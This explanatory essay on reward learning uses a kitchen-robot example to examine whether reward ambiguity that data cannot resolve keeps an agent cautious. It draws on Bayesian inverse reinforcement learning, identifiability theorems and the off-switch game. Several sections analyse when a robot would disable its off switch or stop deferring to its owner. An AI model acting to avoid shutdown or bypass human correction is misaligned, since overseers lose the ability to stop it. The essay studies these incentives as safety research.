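# Reward ambiguity that data cannot resolve, and whether it keeps an agent cautious

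## Reward learning and the question of lasting caution

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. The system watches someone at work, or collects their choices between alternatives, and infers a *reward function* instead of having the designer write the goal down. A reward function is a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes, and the system tries to maximise that score over time. Several reward functions often fit the same behaviour equally well, and for some kinds of behaviour this remains true however much of it the system sees. Some researchers have seen an advantage in this uncertainty, because a machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to act cautiously and accept correction, but it is much less clear whether that reason lasts.

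### A kitchen as a decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, a model of choices made in sequence. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a household robot that clears the kitchen table every evening, it includes what lies on the table, where the robot stands, and what it holds. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as lifting a cup or putting a newspaper in the recycling box. The *dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state; a wet cup might slip from the gripper one time in a hundred. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

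*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a common setup in which later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, a point three steps away is worth about 0.73 now. An optimal policy has the highest discounted total on average.

Given all these parts, finding a good policy is a computational problem, but the reward is usually missing. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as a case where a designer can write the reward down: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. Nobody can do the same for a kitchen robot, because its owner cares about crumbs, chipped cups, noise after ten o'clock and many other things that she would think to mention only after the robot got them wrong.

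### From behaviour to a posterior

So the robot has to learn the reward. The owner can clear the table herself for a few weeks while the robot watches. Researchers call inferring the reward from such demonstrations *inverse reinforcement learning*. Or she can watch two short recordings of the robot at work and pick the better one. Van Roy describes a model in which the chance that she picks a recording depends on how far its total reward exceeds the other's. The chance is 50 per cent if the totals are equal and about 88 per cent if the recording leads by two points.

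Neither kind of data gives certainty after one evening, and a natural way to keep track of the doubt is to spread probability over many candidate rewards. The probabilities before any data are the *prior*. The probabilities after the data are the *posterior*, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward, D the demonstrations, P(R) the prior, and P(D | R) the probability that the owner would have acted as she did if R were what she wanted. Calculating P(D | R) requires a model of how the owner chooses actions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows common practice and assumes that she takes each action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the action's long-run reward and c expresses confidence in her competence. Under this assumption, she is more likely to make good choices than bad ones but can still make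 mistakes.

Suppose the robot does not know whether its owner wants to keep the day's newspaper. Recycling it scores 1 if she wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it, while leaving it on the table scores 0 either way. If c is 0.2, representing an owner who is tired by the evening and not very consistent, she would recycle an unwanted paper with probability 0.55 and a wanted one, by mistake, with probability 0.12. If the robot starts with even odds, the probability that she wants to keep the paper drops to 18 per cent after it sees her recycle it once. It drops below 5 per cent after a second evening and to about 1 per cent after a third.

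### Why doubt looked like a safeguard

Suppose the robot can now act, and can also ask the owner first, which loses it 0.2 points for the interruption. At even odds, recycling the paper without asking has an expected score of −4.5, while asking and then doing as the owner says has an expected score of 0.3, so the robot asks. It still asks when the chance that recycling is a mistake is 18 per cent or 5 per cent. With these numbers the break-even point is 2 per cent, so at 1 per cent the robot recycles the paper without asking. Its caution follows from its uncertainty, the size of the possible loss and the owner's ability to answer, rather than from a programmed rule to be polite.

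Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made this the basis of a general proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist anyone who interferes with it, because interference lowers its score. He proposes that machines pursue human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from human behaviour. If the owner takes the newspaper out of the gripper, such a robot gains evidence about what the owner wants done with newspapers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that can either accept or prevent its own shutdown.

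Researchers study these situations as *assistance games*, in which the human knows the objective, the robot does not, and both aim to maximise it. How much the robot learns from the human's action depends on what she would have done had she wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as distinctive of such games. If she would leave the newspaper where it is whatever she wanted, the robot learns nothing from seeing her leave it.

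Russell has sometimes expressed this hope without a time limit. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes him as saying that such machines "will always defer to humans", however intelligent they become. The calculation in the newspaper example does not support "always". The robot stopped asking after three evenings, and it was right to stop, since asking about newspapers forever would be a nuisance. When an agent is cautious because it is uncertain, its caution ends once data remove the uncertainty.

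### The doubt that stays

After a month the robot knows what to do with newspapers, but not what the owner wants in general. Two rewards fit everything it has seen. The *clear-table reward* gives a point for recycling any loose paper. The *newspapers-only reward* gives a point for recycling a newspaper and subtracts 10 points for recycling any other paper. Only newspapers have been on the table so far, so both rewards give the owner's behaviour the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds the same as in the prior, however many more evenings like these the robot sees. The two rewards belong to the same equivalence class, the set of rewards that predict the same data.

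If an agent is cautious because it is uncertain about the reward, and some of that uncertainty can never be resolved, then some of its caution may be permanent too. The designer would then have a safeguard that further learning could not remove. Russell comes close to the second premise in Maggie Jackson's 2024 essay in *Skeptic*, where he recalls realising that an AI's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent".

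Doubt affects the robot's conduct only where the candidate rewards recommend different actions. On every evening so far, the clear-table reward and the newspapers-only reward have both favoured recycling the newspaper, so the robot can be unsure which is right and never hesitate. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity does no harm in an application if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome there. In that case, ambiguity doesn't make the agent more cautious either. Doubt that no training data can resolve will usually make no difference during training, because the robot is meeting the same situations from which the data came.

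Then one evening the owner's daughter leaves a drawing on the table. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it now meets. The two rewards now differ by 11 points for putting the drawing in the box, so the agent's doubt about which reward is right matters after a month in which it made no difference.

Whether the robot acts on it depends on whether it still has both rewards on record, and often it will not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods, including the most popular ones, pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. With a neural network, there may be no explicit choice. The method's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one of several solutions that fit the data equally well, determines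 which reward the network learns during training. A network that has learned to score objects by whether they are thin, flat and pale will send the drawing to the recycling without hesitation, even though its record with newspapers is perfect. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists a shift in inputs as one way a model that does well in training can go on to act unsafely.

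### Two readings of "no amount of data"

The claim that no amount of data can determine what the reward is has a weak reading and a strong one, and an agent is more likely to stay cautious under one than under the other.

On the weak reading, no amount of data *of the kind and from the environments used so far* will resolve the ambiguity, but different data may. In the kitchen example, a thousand evenings with newspapers would not change the odds, but one evening with a drawing would. If the robot gives the newspapers-only reward a probability of 5 per cent and then sees the owner clear the table but leave a drawing where it lies, that probability rises to a little over 9 per cent, under the same model of her behaviour as before. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the possibility of learning more from new environments. A learner can combine demonstrations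 from several environments in one posterior by multiplying their likelihoods, so a designer can choose environments in which the remaining rewards predict different behaviour.

The strong reading is that no human behaviour would settle the reward, whether in another kitchen, in a comparison, or in answer to a question. Skalse's thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describes a difficulty that points this way. To infer reward from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how the two are related, and in people that relationship is too complex for any simple model to capture in full. If the owner throws the drawing away, she may not care for it, or she may have been too tired to look. The robot's conclusion depends on the value of c, which somebody had to assume. Observing her on more evenings does not help if both explanations fit every evening.

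Changing preferences could keep the robot cautious even if data could resolve every ambiguity. Russell names the plasticity of human preferences as an open problem, and an owner who starts saving newspapers for a school project gives the robot a new reason for doubt. Evidence can resolve each such doubt, but more arise as preferences keep changing.

### What an agent can do with its doubt

Suppose the drawing is on the table and the robot assigns a 5 per cent probability to the newspapers-only reward. As before, asking the question lowers the score by 0.2, and the owner is at home and able to answer. The robot's options then score as follows.

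| Action | Clear-table reward | Newspapers-only reward | Average at 95 to 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle the drawing | 1 | −10 | 0.45 | −10 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.75 | −0.2 |

An agent can *average over the doubt*, as an expected-reward agent does by maximising reward averaged over its posterior. This is the standard choice for good reason. Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that optimising for the mean of the posterior minimises the expected loss, a result that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) takes up. If the owner is away and the robot must either recycle the drawing or leave it, averaging leads it to recycle the drawing. The decision switches when the newspapers-only reward has a probability of about 9 per cent, so at 20 per cent the robot would have left the drawing alone. The newspaper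 evenings cannot change that probability, so whether the robot is careful depends on its prior.

An agent can also *guard against the worst case* by maximising reward under the least favourable reward function that it still considers plausible. Such an agent leaves the drawing on the table even if the chance that recycling it is a mistake is one in a million, because it ignores probabilities. It would also leave leaflets and old envelopes, so the table would slowly fill up. The agent's choice depends on how it measures the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli measure the loss in planning as the shortfall from the best possible result under each reward function. On that measure, leaving the drawing can fall short by 1, recycling it by 10 and asking by only 0.2, so a robot that minimises its worst shortfall asks.

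*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) describes policies that fall between averaging and planning for the worst case. These *k-of-N* policies are chosen to do well on average across the k least favourable of N sampled rewards, so 10 of 10 is the same as averaging and 1 of 20 is close to the worst case. When a full posterior takes too much computation, designers often train several models on the same task, called an *ensemble*, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble helps with the drawing only if its members disagree about drawings. If they share an inductive bias, they may all have learned to recycle whatever is flat and pale.

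The remaining response is to *seek an answer*. Van Roy recommends this wherever uncertainty about the reward carries a large risk, and it has the best average in the table. It can be combined with either of the other responses. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policies for expected return or for a risk-averse criterion, and lets the learner choose the starting point for the next demonstration that would most reduce its uncertainty. How cautious a system must be also depends on whether someone can step in. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that when the reward is uncertain, a system that acts alone must be more risk-averse than one that gives advice, because no one can stop its bad decisions before they take effect.

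Asking is useful only when the owner's answer could help distinguish between the candidate rewards. If, on the strong reading, the owner would give the same reply whichever reward was true, asking lowers the score by 0.2 and provides no new information. The expected score of asking then falls to 0.25, against 0.45 for recycling the drawing at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general rule that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate rewards were its known goal. An expected-reward robot therefore recycles the drawing without asking, with a 5 per cent doubt that will never shrink. A worst-case robot leaves the drawing on the table, and keeps leaving drawings there for as long as it considers the newspapers-only reward plausible.

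## What a learner with unlimited demonstrations still does not know

The clear-table reward and the newspapers-only reward are two of the infinitely many rewards that fit a month of data about newspapers. Many of these rewards express the same preferences in different ways, but others would change what the robot does when something new is on the table. Skalse and colleagues worked out which of these differences a learner can detect from an unlimited supply of each common kind of data.

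### How data sort rewards into classes

A data source can be modeled as a function f from rewards to data. For demonstrations, f(R) is exactly how often a person who wants R takes each action in each situation, which is what a learner would know after watching her forever. If her true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*). It can then narrow her reward down to the equivalence class of R*, the set of rewards that would produce the same data, but it can't tell which reward in that set is hers.

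A second function, g, stands for the application, meaning whatever someone wants to work out from the reward. It might return the best policy for this kitchen. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

which is the earlier condition, that all rewards fitting the data lead to the same outcome, in exact form. Nobody can therefore judge whether an ambiguity matters by looking at the data alone. A month of evenings may be enough for clearing the table and useless for estimating how much the owner would mind a broken cup.

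The same comparison ranks data sources. One source is at least as informative as another if it can separate every pair of rewards that the other can. Sometimes each of two sources separates pairs that the other cannot, and a learner with both is then left with less ambiguity than it would be with either alone. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so a designer who adds comparisons to demonstrations may gain less than she hopes.

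### Shaping, scaling and unreachable situations

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known blind spot in 1999 under the name *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states in which the task is over. Then change the reward as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount rate. Suppose loading a cup into the dishwasher scores 10 points, every other action scores 0, and γ is 0.9. Lifting the cup and loading it one step later then has a discounted total of 9. If the state of holding a cup has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, lifting the cup scores 4.5 and loading it scores 5, and the discounted total is still 9. With these potentials, a robot that lifts the cup and then puts it back down scores 4.5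 and then −5, which is discounted to −4.5, so its total is 0, the same as under the original reward.

Shaping changes the total reward from a starting state s by −Φ(s) whatever the robot does next, so it cannot change which choice is best. This holds in every environment with the same discount rate.

*Scaling* multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. An optimal demonstrator behaves the same whether a clean table is worth 1 point or 100. A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the scale, if the learner knows how her mistakes depend on the stakes. In the model of comparisons described earlier, when one recording is worth two points more than the other, the owner picks it about 88 per cent of the time. If all her rewards were twice as large, the gap would be four points and she would pick it about 98 per cent of the time, so a learner can infer the scale from her error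 rate. This works only if the learner assumes a particular level of noise. A learner that doesn't know how rational the owner is cannot tell whether she makes few mistakes because her rewards are large or because she chooses carefully.

The third kind of freedom is in the reward for *unreachable* situations, which no sequence of actions from the usual starting points can bring about. If drawings can never reach the table, the reward for throwing one away can be any number without affecting a single demonstration. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues imply the following.

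| Data, in unlimited supply | Shaping | Scaling | Rewards in unreachable situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal demonstrator | Open | Open | Open |
| Behaviour of a demonstrator with known noise | Open | Settled | Open |
| Noisy comparisons of whole recordings | Open if Φ is equal at all starting states | Settled | Open |
| Noisy comparisons of clips that begin anywhere | Settled | Settled | Settled if physically possible |
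| Noiseless comparisons of such clips | Settled | Open | In some environments, only their order |

The fourth row is the most promising because a clip can begin in a situation that never arises in the kitchen. A designer can stage one with a drawing on the table and ask the owner to judge it. Demonstrations also do not determine how a step's reward divides among its possible outcomes, which matters once the dynamics change.

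These results hold for a finite number of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main one to continuous spaces, for demonstrators who balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied. With the starting conditions and dynamics fixed, such demonstrations determine the reward except for shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy.

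A learner can do better if it sees demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the same kind of demonstrator, with rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and proved that a learner can then recover the reward up to a constant. The cup example illustrates why the discount rate helps. At a rate of 0.5, lifting a cup and putting it down again nets 2 points under the shaped reward but still nothing under the original, so the two rewards no longer predict the same mistakes.

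### Which differences could ever matter

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates *representational* ambiguity, between rewards that recommend the same behaviour in every environment, from *experimental* ambiguity, which comes from the particular environments in which the learner observed behaviour. Scaling the reward or adding the same constant to every state's reward creates representational ambiguity. Whether four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 is a choice of units, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ambiguity in the drawing is experimental. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), argues that a learner need only find the set of rewards that are equivalent across all tasks, since the remaining ambiguity is "merely representational and of no real consequence".

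That is correct for a learner that has found this set. An agent that still averages over several sets has to be more careful, because the average depends on the units. When the newspapers-only reward had a probability of 5 per cent and the owner was away, recycling the drawing had an average score of 0.45. Suppose the newspapers-only reward is doubled, so that a recycled newspaper earns 2 points and any other recycled paper loses 20. An optimal owner with this reward would behave exactly as before in every kitchen, but the average score of recycling the drawing falls to −0.05, and the robot leaves it alone. Its caution here depends on the units somebody chose when writing down the prior.

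### What the posterior converges to

How much doubt remains after unlimited data follows from Bayes' rule in two lines. Write each reward as a pair (c, u), where c is its equivalence class and u says which member of the class it is. The data depend only on c, so P(D | c, u) = P(D | c), and therefore

P(c, u | D) = P(D | c) · P(c) · P(u | c) / P(D) = P(c | D) · P(u | c)

The first factor on the right is the posterior over classes. The second is the prior over members of a class and does not depend on the data D. As demonstrations accumulate, the first factor approaches 1 for the true class, if the prior did not exclude that class and the usual conditions for convergence hold. The learner therefore ends up with its prior restricted to the true class.

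Statisticians knew that unlimited data can leave a quantity undetermined well before anyone applied this limit to rewards. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, derives the limit for health research, where imperfect diagnostic tests can leave the true rate of a disease uncertain no matter how many patients are tested. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a corresponding result for its own method of learning rewards: the posterior contracts to the equivalence class of the reward that generated the data.

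Bayesians have differed over how serious this problem is. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in San Martin and Gonzalez, 2010). He was right in the sense that Bayes' rule gives a usable posterior whenever the prior is a proper probability distribution, and an agent can act on that posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, replied that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". For some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior, so the choice of prior determines the answer.

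Suppose the owner kept her study locked throughout the robot's training. The designer estimates from other households that being in the study has a value of −10 with probability 0.2 (the owner hates having her papers disturbed), 0 with probability 0.5, and +3 with probability 0.3 (there are cups in there to collect). The designer treats these probabilities as independent of everything the robot might learn elsewhere, so they are the same after ten million demonstrations in the kitchen as after ten.

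Doubt shrinks when the data bear on the unknown quantity. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through the standard case of a learner that repeatedly measures an unknown average with random error. If the prior and the measurement error both have a variance of 1, the posterior variance after n measurements is 1/(1 + n), which is about 0.09 after ten measurements and one ten-millionth after ten million. The variance for the study, by contrast, stays at its starting value of about 21.5.

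If the owner leaves the door open, an expected-reward agent compares 0 for staying out with an average of −1.1 for being inside, and stays out. This caution comes from the probabilities the designer chose, so experience in the kitchen could not have produced it and will not reduce it. If the designer had set the probability of −10 to 0.05 and that of 0 to 0.65, the average would have been 0.4, and the robot would have gone in after any number of demonstrations.

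### When the prior connects seen and unseen places

That conclusion depended heavily on the assumption of independence, which few designers would make. A person who chases the robot out of her bedroom probably doesn't want it in her study either. Poirier distinguished two ways data can be uninformative, and *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) builds on the distinction. Once the learner knows the class, it learns nothing about the member from further data. But learning the class can itself change the probabilities of the members, if the prior links class and member.

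Suppose the designer believes that four in ten owners guard their privacy and six in ten are easy-going, and that the robot can learn which kind its owner is from their behavior in the other rooms. The following numbers leave the overall prior for the study unchanged.

| | Study worth −10 | Worth 0 | Worth +3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| Owner guards her privacy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | −4.22 |
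| Owner is easy-going | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Demonstrations elsewhere now change what the robot expects in a room it has never entered. With an easy-going owner, the probability of −10 falls from 20 per cent towards 4 per cent, but no number of further demonstrations would take it below that. An expected-reward agent begins to enter the study once it puts the probability that she guards her privacy below about 19 per cent.

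In many of the models Gustafson discusses, a sensible prior makes the unidentified part depend strongly on the identified part, and sometimes the data rule out some of the unidentified part's values entirely. The final posterior can then be much narrower than the prior, and he judges that it was usually narrower than one might expect in the models studied so far.

Much of the doubt that looks permanent will shrink, and the caution that depends on it will shrink too. This should happen if the assumed link between rooms is good, but no demonstration in the kitchen can check whether it is. Florens and Simoni give an extreme case, in which each observation is the sum of two unknown numbers plus random error. The data can never determine how the sum divides between them. But if the prior fixes the difference between the two numbers, the posterior will settle on a value for each, and the learner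 will be just as confident when that assumption is false. Similarly, if a designer assumes that all rooms are alike, demonstrations in the kitchen will make the learner confident about the study whether or not the assumption is true.

### If the policy is certain

Ambiguity about the reward can therefore survive unlimited data, but it may not affect what the agent does. Michael Cohen, who had proposed a version of inverse reinforcement learning for very general environments, remarked in an online discussion that where the reward is unidentifiable, a Bayesian agent will not become certain of it even in the limit. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, agreed but did not see the relevance, and asked why one would need certainty about the utility function if one had certainty about the policy. Cohen replied that perhaps they did not disagree, and that he had been making a different point.

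Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem behind Shah's question. They show that, in a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study are sufficient for computing an optimal policy. These include demonstrations from an optimal or a noisily rational person, noisy comparisons, and recordings labelled with their exact total reward. Such data narrow the reward to a class, and every reward in that class gives the same result when used to find an optimal policy in that environment.

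An agent can be entirely unsure which reward in the class is right and still act in its training environment as if it knew, with no added caution. Let π* be a policy that is optimal under every reward in the class, and let V(π, u) be the expected total reward of a policy π if u is the true reward. Then V(π, u) ≤ V(π*, u) for every π and u. The inequality still holds after averaging both sides over u, so an expected-reward agent can do no better than π*. It also holds after taking the minimum of each side over u, so a worst-case agent can follow π* too. The agent would follow π* whatever u turned out to be, so it has no reason to give up any reward to learn u.

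This strongly supports the view that doubts about the reward which data cannot resolve usually make no difference in the environment where the agent learned. But the reward still matters for some purposes. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* distinguishes between using demonstrations to copy someone's behaviour, where the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it helps the copying, and using them to understand what the person wants, where the reward has to be right. An agent that has to act in a new environment is closer to the second case.

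### Where the data leave the policy open

Even in the training environment, the argument fails if rewards in the same class have different best policies. Skalse and colleagues find that this can happen with *noiseless comparisons*, a common data source in which the owner always picks the better of two clips. These comparisons show which outcomes are better but not always by how much, and an agent needs to know how much whenever chance affects the outcome.

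Suppose the robot makes one trip to the dishwasher each evening. It can carry a single cup safely for 1 point, or a stack of cups, which earns 3 points if it arrives intact but falls and breaks one time in ten. Under one reward, a broken stack scores −1, so carrying the stack has an expected score of 2.6 and is the better choice. Under another, a broken stack scores −50, so the expected score falls to −2.3 and the single cup is better. An owner with either reward would rank recordings of the three possible outcomes in the same order, with the intact stack first, the single cup second and the broken stack last. The robot therefore could not learn which policy she wants from these rankings, however many she gave.

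An agent that maximises expected reward carries single cups as long as it gives the second reward a probability above about 33 per cent. If its prior starts above that, the robot stays cautious permanently, even in the kitchen where it trained. This is the kind of safeguard optimists hoped for, but asking the owner better questions would remove it. If she compares gambles instead of finished recordings (one cup for certain, say, against a nine-in-ten chance of an intact stack), her answers determine the reward except for its scale, a restricted form of shaping and its values in unreachable situations. That is enough to determine the policy. Several trips per evening would also help, since she would then have to rank one breakage against a number of intact stacks. An owner who sometimes picks the wrong clip can be more informative than one who never does, because a learner that knows what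 kind of noise affects her choices can use the frequency of her mistakes to infer how much the clips differ in reward.

Optimal demonstrations do fix the policy along the paths that the demonstrator takes, but they say little about places that she could have entered and did not. Suppose the study door was open all along and the owner, who always acts optimally, never went in. For any action a that she avoids in a state s she visits, a reward R that fits her behaviour must satisfy

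E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] < V(s)

where V is the value of a state, meaning the best expected total from there on, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The reward for the step and the discounted value of where it leads must together be worth less than carrying on as usual. If being in the kitchen is worth 2 points, stepping through the door scores nothing in itself and the discount rate is 0.9, the study must be worth less than 2.22. There is no limit in the other direction. Values of 0, −10 and −10,000 fit her behaviour equally well.

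In the earlier example, this rules out the possibility that the study is worth +3. The probability that it is worth −10 rises from 20 to about 29 per cent, and further demonstrations will not change it. The remaining uncertainty makes no practical difference in the training environment, because a robot that copies the owner never enters the study.

In principle, a demonstrator who makes mistakes would settle the question, because she would eventually enter every room, but she might take a very long time to enter the bad ones. With a noise parameter of 1 and only the kitchen and the study to choose from, she would choose a study worth −10 about once in 60,000 evenings. If the study were worth −100, she would in practice never enter it. Skalse and colleagues state that their results describe the limit of infinite data, and that human demonstrators are rarely either perfectly optimal or noisy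 in the assumed way. A real learner will be left with more doubt than the theorems require, mostly about the worst places, because careful people do not go there.

That doubt becomes important once the usual option disappears. Suppose a pipe bursts and staying in the kitchen is now worth −5. An expected-reward agent goes into the study, which is worth about −2.6 on average after discounting. A worst-case agent stays in the flooded kitchen because the study could be worth −10, or −9 after discounting.

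## An off-switch and a doubt that cannot be settled

The robot in the flooded kitchen had to choose alone. People who hope that uncertainty will make machines safer mostly have a different situation in mind, in which someone who knows more about the objective can stop the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced that situation to a single decision, the off-switch game. The game shows how doubt about a reward can lead a robot to defer to that person, and why some doubts never have that effect.

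### Acting at once or waiting for permission

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to its owner. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if it has to, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and then the owner either lets it go ahead, for U, or presses the switch, for 0. The robot wants whatever is best for her but does not know U. She could not write her preferences down for it, but she acts on them when she decides whether to press the switch.

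An owner who always chooses well lets every good plan through and stops every bad one. Waiting for her is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the plain average. Its incentive to defer is the difference between the two:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This difference is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

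Suppose a robot is deciding whether to clear empty jars off a kitchen shelf. Clearing them is worth 10 points if the owner wants the shelf back and −8 if she collects jars, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If the robot waits for her decision, half the time she lets it go ahead, for 10 points, and half the time she stops it, for 0, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The incentive to defer is 4 points, which is the 8-point loss she would prevent multiplied by the one-half chance that she collects jars.

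As with the newspapers, the incentive shrinks as the robot learns. If q is the probability that she collects jars, the incentive is 8q points as long as clearing the shelf looks better than doing nothing. A robot that loses 0.2 points by interrupting her therefore stops waiting once q falls below 2.5 per cent.

The owner also has to be good at choosing. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect owner, and it loses if she might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red button. For less extreme cases, they assume that the owner lets the robot proceed with probability

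π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable owner. If β is 4, waiting is worth 4.1 points in the jar example. If β is 20, it is worth 1.5. At 50 she would let the robot clear the shelf 55 per cent of the time if she wanted the jars gone and 46 per cent of the time if she collected them. Waiting is then worth only 0.9, so the robot clears the shelf without asking.

### An owner who would say yes either way

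The robot could instead be unsure about something else. On one hypothesis, the owner wants the jars gone. On the other, she treasures them and would miss them the next morning, but by the evening she is too tired to object to anything. She says yes in both cases. U is still either 10 or −8 at even odds, so the robot is as uncertain about U as before.

Waiting now yields 10 half the time and −8 the other half, an average of 1, which is the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing from her answer. If interrupting her lowers the reward even slightly, the robot clears the shelf without asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5, because half the time she stops a plan worth 1 on average. In general, if she allows the plan with the same probability p under every candidate reward, waiting is worth p times E[U], and the robot can always do at least as well by acting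 or by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a person to being struck by lightning.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they also derive a formula that separates the two ingredients of deference:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the probability that the owner lets the robot proceed rises as U rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides what the robot would have done by itself. The robot's uncertainty, σ², appears only as a multiplier of her responsiveness to U. If her choice does not respond to U, then π′ is zero, and the product is zero however large σ² is. The only remaining term is the expected loss from an override unrelated to the plan's merits.

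A larger doubt therefore does not make up for an uninformative owner. (A worst-case robot would leave the jars alone, but it would do so because of the possible −8 and would have no more use for her answer.)

### Uncertainty and expected information gain

Michael Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2023), argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that how conservatively an agent acts depends on how much it expects to learn about its utility function, and not, as intuition suggests, on how unsure it is. By the rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state, an agent that cannot learn more acts on the average of its candidate rewards, and Cohen stresses that it does so "no matter how uncertain" it is. The forum page is dated March 2023, but Cohen probably wrote the post in 2019, since a review of alignment research from 2018 and 2019 refers to it.

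The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let wᵢ be the probability that the agent gives to reward Rᵢ. The expected score of a policy is then

Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state at step t and γ is the discount rate. The inner sum on the right, Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ, is the average reward, and once it has been worked out the individual candidates play no further part. The two sides are equal because the agent goes through the same states with the same probabilities whichever reward is true. An informative owner breaks the equality. If she says yes only when she wants the jars gone, the robot clears the shelf in those cases and leaves it in the others, so what it does depends on which reward is true. No single average reward reproduces that behaviour.

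Cohen proposes replacing uncertainty with *expected information gain*, which is how far the agent expects its probabilities to move over some number of future steps. He measures this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The expected information gains for the jars, in bits, are as follows.

| The owner's answer | Doubt before asking | Expected information gain | Value of waiting |
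|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 1 bit | 5 |
| Right nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 4.1 |
| Yes under both rewards | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

The robot does not need a separate desire to learn for this to work. In the discussion under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, one reader thought it would, but another replied that it is enough for the agent to imagine that one utility function has been drawn from its prior and that it will be scored on that function. Learning which function was drawn then helps it score higher.

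Cohen offers the substitution as an intuition, but it needs refining, because doubt matters only when the best action depends on which candidate reward is correct. Suppose clearing the shelf is worth either 10 or 2. The owner could give the robot a full bit of information by telling it which, but the robot would clear the shelf either way, so it has no reason to wait for her.

An agent with no information to gain can still avoid things. When the study was worth −1.1 on average, an expected-reward robot stayed out of it, and it would continue to do so after its last useful observation. But a robot certain that the study was worth −1.1 would behave the same way. Neither would give up 0.2 points to ask about the study or have a reason to leave the decision to the owner.

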